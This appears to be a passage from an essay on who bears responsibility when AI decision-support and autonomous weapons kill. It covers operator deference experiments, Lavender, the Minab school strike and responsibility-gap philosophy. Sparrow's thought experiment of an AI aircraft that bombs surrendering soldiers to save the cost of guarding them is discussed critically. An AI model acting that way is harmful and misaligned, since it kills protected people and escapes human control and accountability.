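For a rational operator who shares the designers' priorities, the human share depends mainly on whether the operator or the machine is better at telling targets from non-targets. Engineers measure this ability as sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a non-target. In the example that Douer and Meyer calculate, the human share falls below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. If the operator is three times as sensitive as the machine, her share is close to 100 percent. If they are equally sensitive, her share is between 40 and 60 percent when both are accurate and between 60 and 80 percent when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her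 mind.

A low share can therefore result from good judgement. An operator who knows that the software is right far more often than she is would make more mistakes by overruling it. The share is hard to use as a regulatory target because regulators could raise it by giving operators worse software. Douer and Meyer conclude that if armed forces keep improving their systems while insisting on a human in the loop, the human may end up there only to satisfy the rule.

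Their model has one exception that seems important for weapons. If the operator and the designers weigh mistakes differently, she should rely less on the machine even when it distinguishes targets better than she does, because better sensors cannot replace her own view of what is worth risking. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, her share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent once their thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten. An officer who thinks killing a civilian is much worse than the designers assumed would have reason to question recommendations to strike, though not recommendations to hold fire.

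Douer and Meyer also find that operators in the loop and on the loop can have the same share, so they think the difference between the two is often smaller than people suppose. Their model gives this result because it ignores time, so only the operator's choice counts. But the difference matters a great deal when targets arrive faster than she can look at them, because the unexamined ones are spared if she is in the loop and attacked if she is on it.

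### How far people defer

Real operators aren't perfectly rational and may not know how good their software is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and with how much they felt they had contributed.

In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors at a factory. In each trial, they saw a rectangle on a screen and judged whether it was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items were usually longer. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item. The experimenters made the lengths of intact and defective items overlap heavily for half the students, who were therefore weak judges, and less heavily for the rest. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 69 percent of items correctly and one that classified 87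 percent correctly. They did 100 trials with each, and only the second 50 counted. They gained one point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

In the second experiment, 30 other students, all weak judges, used two systems with the same high sensitivity. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other had a very low alarm threshold, so it flagged 99.6 percent of defective items but also 65 percent of intact ones.

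| Student and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate student, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate student, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak student, accurate system | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: weak student, accurate system with low alarm threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

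Across the six group averages, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, which shows that they rose and fell together but not that they were close in size. The model was far off for weak students with an accurate system, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. Their extra contribution made the results worse. In the first experiment, the students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute the extra contribution to overconfidence, which earlier studies also found in people who perform badly.

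The students' sense of their own contribution closely followed their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94. But a further analysis of both experiments found that this sense depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed. An officer's feeling that she made a decision is therefore some evidence that she did, but it could mislead her if she misjudges how good her software is.

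The experimenters also asked whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 for the weak system and 4.3 to 5.0 for the accurate one. If soldiers and the public think the same way, they will expect less of operators as software improves, even if the official rules don't change.

The students were too reluctant to trust the machine, but the same may not be true of officers. The students could see every rectangle themselves, had up to 30 seconds to look at it, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. An officer who approves a strike on a building may see only what the software shows her and may never learn whether she was right.

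### Wrong advice at West Point

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when they have reason to think it reliable. Both can cause deaths. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes in 1988 as a case of aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

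Few experiments had studied either failing among soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed 236 of its cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, drawn from a larger 2022 survey. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of ten or seven seconds. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then change their minds. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the experimenters described the source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

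Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds (143 of 1,592), and the cadets in 3.9 percent (20 of 516), a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2 percent for the public (95 percent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 percent for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1). These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

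The public and the cadets appeared almost equally averse to algorithms. According to the study, the public rejected correct advice in 45.1 percent of rounds and the cadets in 44.4 percent, so both erred far more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. But these figures are probably inflated. They are supposed to include only cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, and the totals are too large for that. Since four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, 702 people doing five easy rounds each should have produced about 1,560 rounds with such advice, close to the 1,592 reported. The advice was correct in roughly 800 of them, so 718 rejections would mean that the public rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. It is more likely that in many of those 718 rounds the participant had already identified the aircraft correctly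 and had no reason to change the answer.

The automation bias result does not have this problem, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who switched to the wrong one must have started with the right one. The count may understate the cadets' advantage. They identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they probably had more right answers to switch away from.

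It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality and were surveyed three years later, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they had chosen to study for a career in which such mistakes matter.

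The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. The sources described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others, so the cadets were responding to a claim that a manufacturer could also make, rather than to the software's performance. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would usually make sense to give more weight to a well-tested system.

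The experiment could detect automation bias only when someone followed wrong advice, not when someone overlooked a danger because the machine gave no warning. It also doesn't show how officers behave after months with a system that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this holds for targeting systems, users become less likely to catch the remaining mistakes as the systems improve.

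### Lavender and the time spent on each name

The Israeli army has used two decision support systems in Gaza, Lavender and Gospel, to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports claimed that Lavender generated names and that operators then had only seconds to decide on each strike. If this was the usual practice, an operator could have checked little beyond what was on the screen. She would have had no time to find out why the software had linked a man to an armed group, or whether somebody else was now using his phone.

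Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* article, they write that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and say that the controversy lies outside their study, so the footnote should not count as a refutation.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a commander who accepts a lower level of confidence gets a longer list. A team working for eight hours would have almost five minutes for each name on a list of 100, but only 29 seconds for each on a list of 1,000. Commanders could therefore have caused the hurried reviews without setting a time limit.

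The accounts differ on who made the important decision. If operators had enough time and evidence to reject names, their approvals could have been decisions of their own. If commanders had settled how much doubt was acceptable and operators only confirmed that a name met the standard, the commanders decided how many mistakes to risk, and giving the operators another ten minutes would have changed little. Logs of how long each review took, what the operator opened and how often she refused would help distinguish these cases. The refusal rate alone would not be enough, as the coin-tosser example shows.

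### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Straits Times' later *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

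The best-supported part of the account is that the targeting data was out of date. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike the school had its own website, but American databases still listed the site as military. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

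According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database used to develop targets. Others reviewed the building in later years but did not update that database. Long preparation did not protect the school, because reviewers kept returning to a record that nobody had corrected. An officer could have studied that record for an hour and still made the mistake, but might have seen the playground in ten minutes with a recent satellite picture.

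Lack of time may still have contributed. Officials said the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. The first day's strike rate does not show how long anyone spent on this target.

AI's role in the strike is less clear. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff process targets. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, but this does not show that Claude did either for the school strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows that software chose the school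 as a target on its own. Zee News says there is no evidence of a malfunction. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation blamed the way people used the software, saying that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. If this is right, those staff assumed the record was sound because Maven gave no warning, a kind of error that the West Point experiment could not test. In March, former military officials had told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. The two explanations are compatible, since wrongly expecting software to perform a check is a human error.

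Most of these details come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Several newspapers have repeated them, but that is not independent confirmation. In mid-October the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing, although officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it at least until after the November elections. The report could show who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen and whether the software had ranked the target. So far there is good evidence that the record was out of date, fairly good evidence that people had several chances to correct it, and weaker evidence that reliance on Maven made them less careful.

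A low score on Douer and Meyer's measure for the last person in the chain doesn't mean that people had little to do with the outcome. The officers' share would be close to zero if they approved nearly everything Maven showed them, but people had classified the site as military, kept the analyst's note in a separate system and let the old entry stand. The formula would count that entry among the automation's variables simply because it reached the officers through a computer, so the measure could easily be misused to attribute the strike on the school to the machine.

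Palantir has since treated the strike as a fault to correct, building tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such a tool might have saved the school if it could have read the 2019 note. Others are treating the strike as a wrong, including a UN-backed fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab, and members of Congress, who want the Pentagon to release its report. Neither response settles whether the officer who approved the target can fairly be blamed. The new tools may help the next officer in her position if she doesn't take the lack of a flag as proof that somebody has checked the target.

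## The argument that humans must remain responsible

If it is unfair to blame the officer who approved the strike on the school in Minab, there may be nobody else to blame. Some philosophers expect more capable weapons to make this common in war, and conclude that armed forces should not use such weapons.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. Matthias began with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operating manual for an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave in normal use. An operator who follows the manual can predict the results, so he has control of the machine and accepts responsibility for those results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle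 is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Learning machines upset this arrangement because nobody can specify in advance what they will do. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the system had changed its own settings since installation. Nor is the mistake a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does. He thought it unrealistic for society to give up such machines, which left it facing a gap in responsibility.

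He conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. This is a large concession because it shifts attention from what the lifts did that day to an earlier decision that somebody did control. Several replies to the argument about weapons shift attention in the same way.

### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or confused its orders. It registers that they are surrendering and bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. We would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom we should charge here. His argument runs as follows:

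1. A war can be just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. It is therefore wrong to use a weapon that typically makes this impossible.
2. We cannot fairly hold the programmers responsible, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible, because her orders influenced the weapon's choice but did not determine it.
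4. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, because we cannot punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is a better candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow does not state the fifth step, but his argument depends on it. Most of his critics agree that the weapon itself cannot be held responsible, so the dispute is mainly about whether the people involved can be, and whether anyone has to be.

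Sparrow compares a weapon that escapes its commander's control, but is not responsible for what it does, to a child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not determine, but he understands too little of what he is doing to deserve punishment. Sparrow thought that nobody is responsible when such children kill civilians, and he expected autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. The comparison may help his opponents more than it helps him, because a warlord who gives rifles to ten-year-olds and sends them into a village seems responsible for the deaths there, even though he did not control the shooting.

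### Whether someone must be responsible

Sparrow gave two reasons for requiring a responsible person. The first is respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he wrote, we treat them "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who decided on their deaths or why. The second is that responsibility affects how people fight, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying someone responsible. Himmelreich (2019), a philosopher who rejects Sparrow's argument, traces the concern to the just war theorist Michael Walzer, who held that there is no justice in war without people who are ultimately responsible.

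Sparrow regarded accidents in war as regrettable but inevitable, so he did not require that someone be responsible for every death. A weapon fails his test only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought anti-personnel mines fail, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who will step on one.

Sparrow's principle can require an army to use the weapon that kills more civilians. Suppose an army can attack a town with artillery, which will kill ten civilians, or with autonomous drones, which will kill two. If someone can answer for the artillery but nobody can answer for the drones, the principle rules out the drones, and eight more people die. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, that commanders do not stay innocent by refusing a more precise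 system to keep themselves morally safe. Choosing the weapon that is more likely to kill civilians seems a strange way to show them respect, even if, as Sparrow could answer, respect does not depend on the number of deaths. His principle is more convincing as a demand that armies arrange for someone to answer than as a ban that applies no matter how many more people die.

Himmelreich also hesitates to treat every responsibility gap as a problem. He notes that if a gap opens whenever something acts without being able to bear responsibility, then animals create gaps too. When an army guard dog mauls a child, people ask what its handler did, and few conclude that armies must never use dogs.

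### Knowingly taking a risk

Sparrow accepted that negligent programmers are to blame. But he thought that if they warned the army about a weapon's limits, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. He also compared the makers of a learning weapon to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison is weak, because parents don't design their children for combat or decide how many tests they must pass first. Engineers can also stop a weapon from learning during a mission, which Miller (2025), another Australian philosopher, thinks would make it more predictable. It would still not be fully predictable, because even a fixed neural network can make errors in scenes unlike any in its training data.

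Sparrow next considered the commander's responsibility. Armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands off target, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that risk. Sparrow thought the same reasoning applies to existing weapons, including somewhat unpredictable ones, but fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then have to answer for decisions she did not control.

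Himmelreich replies that the commander did control whether the weapon caused harm, since she could have left it in its hangar. He limits this claim to commanders who have a real choice, where deploying the weapon risks harm that leaving it behind does not. In those cases, it doesn't matter that she could not control who would die. A murderer who leaves it to chance which of two people he kills is responsible for the death, even if he hoped to kill the other.

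This reply deals only with control. Himmelreich deliberately sets aside what the commander knew, and the commander might have had good reason to think the weapon was safe. Miller adds knowledge as a condition, holding that politicians and commanders are responsible for the unjust harm a weapon does if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable and deployed it anyway. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility.

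These replies show that someone is usually responsible for taking the risk, but not that anyone deserves blame. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks a civilian vehicle by mistake in two out of 1,000 missions, and that artillery, the only alternative, kills civilians in ten out of 1,000. A commander with good reason to attack sends the drone, and it kills a family in their car. She knew the risk and has to explain her decision to the survivors. But she also chose the weapon less likely to kill civilians, and it is hard to say what she did wrong.

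Her case shows that Sparrow uses "responsible" in two senses, which is partly why his argument seems convincing. His reasons for requiring a responsible person, such as the relatives' claim to an answer, mostly support holding someone accountable. His reasons for excusing the commander concern whether it would be fair to blame and punish her. If "responsible" means accountable, she can be the responsible person, and the weapon passes his test. If it means blameworthy, ordinary wars often fail the test too, because careful soldiers with ordinary weapons also kill civilians by mistake.

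Sparrow's own example is his best defence. The relatives of the soldiers who tried to surrender would want someone punished, and an error rate would not satisfy them, because the bombing was not an error. But the example depends on an aircraft that recognises a surrender and has its own reasons for ignoring it. A weapon can count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive without either ability, as the Harpy drone shows. Sparrow's aircraft is less far-fetched than it was in 2007, since a language model can now write out reasons for an action, though it is disputed whether the model acts on those reasons. For the weapons that armies are known to use, the comparison with artillery still seems better.

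### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow also relied on the more general principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. This is hard to accept, because one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. A man who hires a contract killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer chose to commit it and is responsible too.

Kevin Schieman, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, makes a similar point about armies in *The Soldier's Share*. Soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, not only their own, so by Sparrow's standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously. In Schieman's view, the people who kill in war always share responsibility with those who direct them, but even a sophisticated weapon is a tool and bears none. He finds this more frightening than a responsibility gap, since many people may come to share the blame for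 wrongful killing that machines do on their behalf.

It could also happen that many people share a death and none of them did anything wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit has shown that a group can even reach a decision that every member opposes. In a military version of his puzzle, three officers sit on a targeting board, and each thinks a strike is acceptable only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

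| | Is the building military? | Have the civilians left? | Is this the least harmful weapon? | Should we strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the board votes on each question separately, it answers yes to all three by two to one and approves the strike. Yet each officer can truthfully say that she thought the strike was wrong. We could hold the board responsible as a body, much as we do companies and states. But the officers also knew how the board would combine their votes, and any of them could have objected when she saw the result. Much the same would be true if software answered one of the questions or counted the votes.

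Holding a group responsible fills a gap in accountability better than it fills a gap in blame. A board can explain its decision, and a state can compensate the victims, but neither can feel guilt or go to prison. This may satisfy people who want an answer, but probably not those who want a culprit.

### Answering for subordinates

Armies have long held commanders responsible for people they do not fully control. Schieman's main case is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and three others left their post and raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl in her home, where Green also shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had enlisted him despite a criminal record. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had listed his interests on a medical form as "None other than killing Iraqis". His superiors left him on duty.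 Schieman blames them for this, and thinks their guilt does not reduce Green's. By the same reasoning, he would blame a commander who deploys a weapon despite strong evidence that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers.

This is convincing when commanders ignore warnings, but less helpful when there were none. Green also bore the guilt of the person who does the killing. Sparrow worries about this share of the guilt when a machine takes the soldier's place, and Schieman assigns it to those who gave the machine the task. But if they tested the weapon properly and used it carefully, they may not be guilty. In that case, either nobody is to blame or we blame the commander for more than she did.

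Filler describes a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler concludes that commanders can delegate the execution of a task, to people or to machines, but not the responsibility for it. In his view, an institution's choices cause an accountability gap, not the technology. He worries that leaders will use software as a "moral car wash", so that they experience a killing as technically authorised rather than as their own act.

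The captain's case shows that people can be held accountable because of their role, without much investigation of personal fault. But losing a command is a much lighter sanction than a conviction for a war crime, so a practice that justifies removing a captain may not justify convicting an officer. The example therefore doesn't resolve Sparrow's concern that an officer would be punished for an atrocity she could not have prevented.

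In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, ask whether this kind of responsibility fits how people think and feel. They first report some encouraging evidence. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented Sparrow's scenario to people in Japan, Germany and the United States, comparing a commander who sends a human pilot with one who sends an autonomous system. The Japanese participants held both commanders equally responsible, while the Germans and Americans held the one who sent the machine more responsible. In another experiment, people rated their own responsibility higher when they gave orders to a robot than when they gave orders to a human.

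This may seem to conflict with Douer and Meyer's finding that students expected less responsibility of a person whose automated aid was accurate. But those students were judging the operator who uses a system, not the commander who sends it. As machines improve, people might expect less responsibility of operators and more of their commanders.

Less encouragingly, Kneer and Christen also found that participants held a commander who sent a machine less responsible than a human pilot who did the bombing himself. So when a machine replaced the pilot, participants did not transfer all of his responsibility to the commander. They may have given some of it to the machine, which many of them were willing to blame.

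The other doubt is about what commanders feel. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for a person's awareness of being the author of an action and its effects. They often measure it by asking people to estimate the time between a movement and its result. People judge the interval to be shorter when they move voluntarily than when the movement is passive, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. According to Oimann and Salatino, Emilie Caspar and her colleagues found that in a hierarchy, the sense of agency weakens both for the person who gives an order and for the person who obeys it. If the same happens with machines, an army could assign responsibility to an officer who hardly feels that she did anything.

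The evidence on machines is mixed, since Oimann and Salatino also cite research in which working with an autonomous system did not weaken people's sense of agency in moral decisions. Estimating a brief delay in a laboratory is also very different from ordering an air strike. They conclude that the psychological findings are a reason for caution but do not rule out command responsibility for machines, since we already hold human commanders responsible whatever they feel. This seems right, because an officer cannot excuse herself by saying that the bombing did not feel like her own act. The findings may be more useful for preventing harm, because an officer who feels less involved in a strike might check it less carefully, though the experiments did not test this.

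### When a person chose the target

Sparrow saw no new ethical problem in weapons that only pursue a target someone else has chosen. He also thought requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He did not expect the requirement to last, because battles would become too fast for human approval and enemies would attack the communications links that approval depends on. The drones that reportedly kept attacking in Ukraine after losing their links are the kind of case he had in mind.

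His argument therefore does not apply to most semi-autonomous weapons. A homing missile that drifts off course and hits a house is like a stray shell, and the questions are whether the officer accepted a reasonable risk and whether the missile worked as promised. But Sparrow added a qualification that matters for decision support systems. He described software that interprets radar data for a fighter pilot and displays other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe, while the pilot decides whether to shoot. Sparrow asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for shooting if the icon is wrong.

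Whether we can blame the pilot depends on what he could have checked. We can blame him if he ignored a radio call from the other aircraft, but not if the icon was all he had and he had good reason to trust it. In that case, we have to ask who gave him a display he could not check and what they knew about its errors. Officers who approve targets on the ground are in a similar position. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that commanders today must exercise command responsibility for target recommendations from AI they did not build.

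A responsibility gap can therefore open even when a person chose the target, for example if a forged message deceives everyone who handles it. Sparrow would count a single case like this as an accident. The problem he described arises only if such cases are typical, which depends largely on how the army organises its reviews. If officers have only seconds for each name, they will often miss errors through no fault of their own. But whoever decided how many names they must review in a day could have foreseen this, so the blame would move up the chain of command to that person.

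Filler expects blame to move down to the operator instead, because senior leaders can plead that they lacked knowledge or control. He also notes that software can record the information it processed and the options it rejected in more detail than a human staff would. Such records could show who was at fault, but only if investigators can obtain them and are willing to publish their findings.

### Responsibility as something people negotiate

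Sparrow and Matthias both reason from the nature of the machine to a conclusion about who can be responsible for it. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), Merel Noorman argues that the technology does not determine whether humans are responsible for what a robot does. That depends on continuing negotiations among the people involved about what the technology should do, what responsibility means and how to assign it. Noorman calls the resulting arrangements "responsibility practices", and uses the introduction of drones in the US armed forces to show how people renegotiate them when a new technology is introduced.

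Matthias's operating manual is a good example of such a practice. Manufacturers and customers worked out that arrangement for machines that do not change, and they can work out another for machines that do. A contract could, for instance, require the manufacturer to retest a weapon after every software update, and an army could name an officer who accepts the remaining risk. If they fail to do this, they are partly responsible for the gap.

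The dispute over the Minab school can be read as a negotiation of this kind. Palantir denies responsibility for the data in its system, while officials say that staff relied on the system too much. The software's design does not determine how responsibility should be divided. If Palantir's position is accepted, armies will have to check their own records, but if buyers insist that such a system should warn them about old intelligence, suppliers will bear more responsibility in future cases.

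Spreen, who ties accountability to social roles, reaches a similar view. He adds that organisations usually spread accountability over several people and, following Luhmann, thinks automation is no better an excuse than human error. He therefore sees military AI as a new form of an old problem, one that armies already have ways of dealing with.

But people can negotiate an unfair arrangement. A general and a contractor might agree that the operator on duty is at fault for every mistake. This would make her accountable without making her guilty, and the people most likely to be killed would have had no part in the agreement. Noorman's account helps explain how particular people come to be held responsible, but judging whether they should be also requires asking what they knew and controlled.

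The "blank check", an idea that Oimann and Salatino mention, is meant to make the arrangement fair by having people agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a military robot does. A general who accepts this along with her rank and pay has less reason to complain if she later loses her post, but a lieutenant who signs because a superior told him to has hardly consented. Even a real volunteer agrees only to bear the consequences, and agreeing to be punished for a killing does not make someone guilty of it.

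### The dignity argument

Many critics also object to autonomous weapons because they think it violates a person's dignity to be killed by something that cannot understand what it is doing. This objection would remain even if a commander accepted full responsibility for a drone, because the drone still would not understand that it was killing a human being.

Miller describes this lack of understanding in detail, although he uses it to support human control and not specifically dignity. He argues that a machine cannot recognise innocence or mercy, or respond to a moral reason as a moral reason. Engineers can only give it physical stand-ins. For example, they might program it to fire only at armed figures in light blue uniforms with nobody else close by. Such a machine may spare a civilian because she has no uniform or weapon, but not because she is innocent.

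One difficulty for the dignity argument is that no weapon understands what it is doing. A defender can reply that the person who fires an ordinary weapon does. But a gunner who shells a distant wood does not know who is in it, and few people think that artillery violates the dignity of enemy soldiers. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons do not violate human dignity merely by being autonomous, since it may make no difference to the people under attack whether a bomber has a crew. Spreen cites Birnbacher and also finds the dignity argument unconvincing.

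Spreen's own reasoning rests on Luhmann's view that automation needs no special ethics. Luhmann gave the example of a pensioner, who is entitled to the correct amount of money and has no reason to care whether a clerk or a machine calculated it. Armies use violence as their means, and Spreen sees no objection in principle to machines taking part in it within the usual legal and ethical limits.

The pension is a poor comparison for killing. People sometimes have a claim to a procedure as well as to a result. A defendant can reasonably object if a computer convicts him without a hearing, even if a judge would have reached the same verdict. An enemy soldier's claim to a procedure is less clear, since nobody gives him a hearing before shooting at him. He does have a claim to be spared if he surrenders. A machine that reliably recognised surrender might satisfy that claim, but it could not decide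 to let a frightened 18-year-old run away when the law allowed it to shoot. Supporters and critics of the dignity argument probably disagree most deeply about whether soldiers are owed even the possibility of such mercy.

Spreen accepts part of the worry. He thinks an army cannot justify using these weapons if nobody is accountable for them, or if it sets things up to hide who is. He also suggests considering what their use communicates to enemies and local civilians, who may take it as a sign that the army does not regard them as fellow human beings. A peacekeeping force could lose a town's trust this way even if its machines never harmed the wrong person, so it would have reason not to use them whether or not they violate anyone's dignity.

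The dignity argument has less force against semi-autonomous weapons, because the officer who selects a target can understand that she is ending someone's life. How well this protects the target's dignity depends on how that understanding affects her decision. If she approves his name after a few seconds, she may know nothing about him except the name and the score next to it.

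## How much control a responsible person needs

An officer who knows only a man's name and score has the final say over whether he dies, but little control over whether he is the right man. She lacks what is usually called meaningful human control. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, when he urged the British government to require such control over "individual attacks". The idea is that people, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and therefore be morally responsible for them. This requires people to have enough influence over a system, and enough understanding of it, to answer for what it does.

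According to Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, Article 36 said little about how much control is enough. Later definitions tend to share four demands, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier reviews. Operators need training and clear information. They must be able to intervene, with enough time to understand what they are seeing. Engineers must make the system predictable and reliable, and somebody must be accountable for it from design to disposal. These demands are sensible, but they don't cover what an army should do when there is too little time to intervene.

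### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. Even a person who changes the outcome may lack control if she cannot think properly in the circumstances or misunderstands what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia keeps her indoors while a neighbour lies injured in the street sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den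 Hoven extend the "process" to include the machines through which people act.

Their first condition is tracking. The whole system, including its operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They adapt the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of what would have happened if the facts had been different. The system should detect children at the target if there were any, and report none if there were none. A system can give a correct answer in one case and still fail this test. An image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The system must be reliable enough for its purpose, though it need not be infallible.

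The database entry for the school in Minab failed this test. Nobody was updating it, so it would have listed the building as military whether sailors or pupils were inside. Such an entry doesn't track a building's use, even when it is correct.

The relevant reasons can be those of designers or legislators as well as operators, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad goals. Tracking these reasons is necessary for control, but it does not guarantee that an attack is justified.

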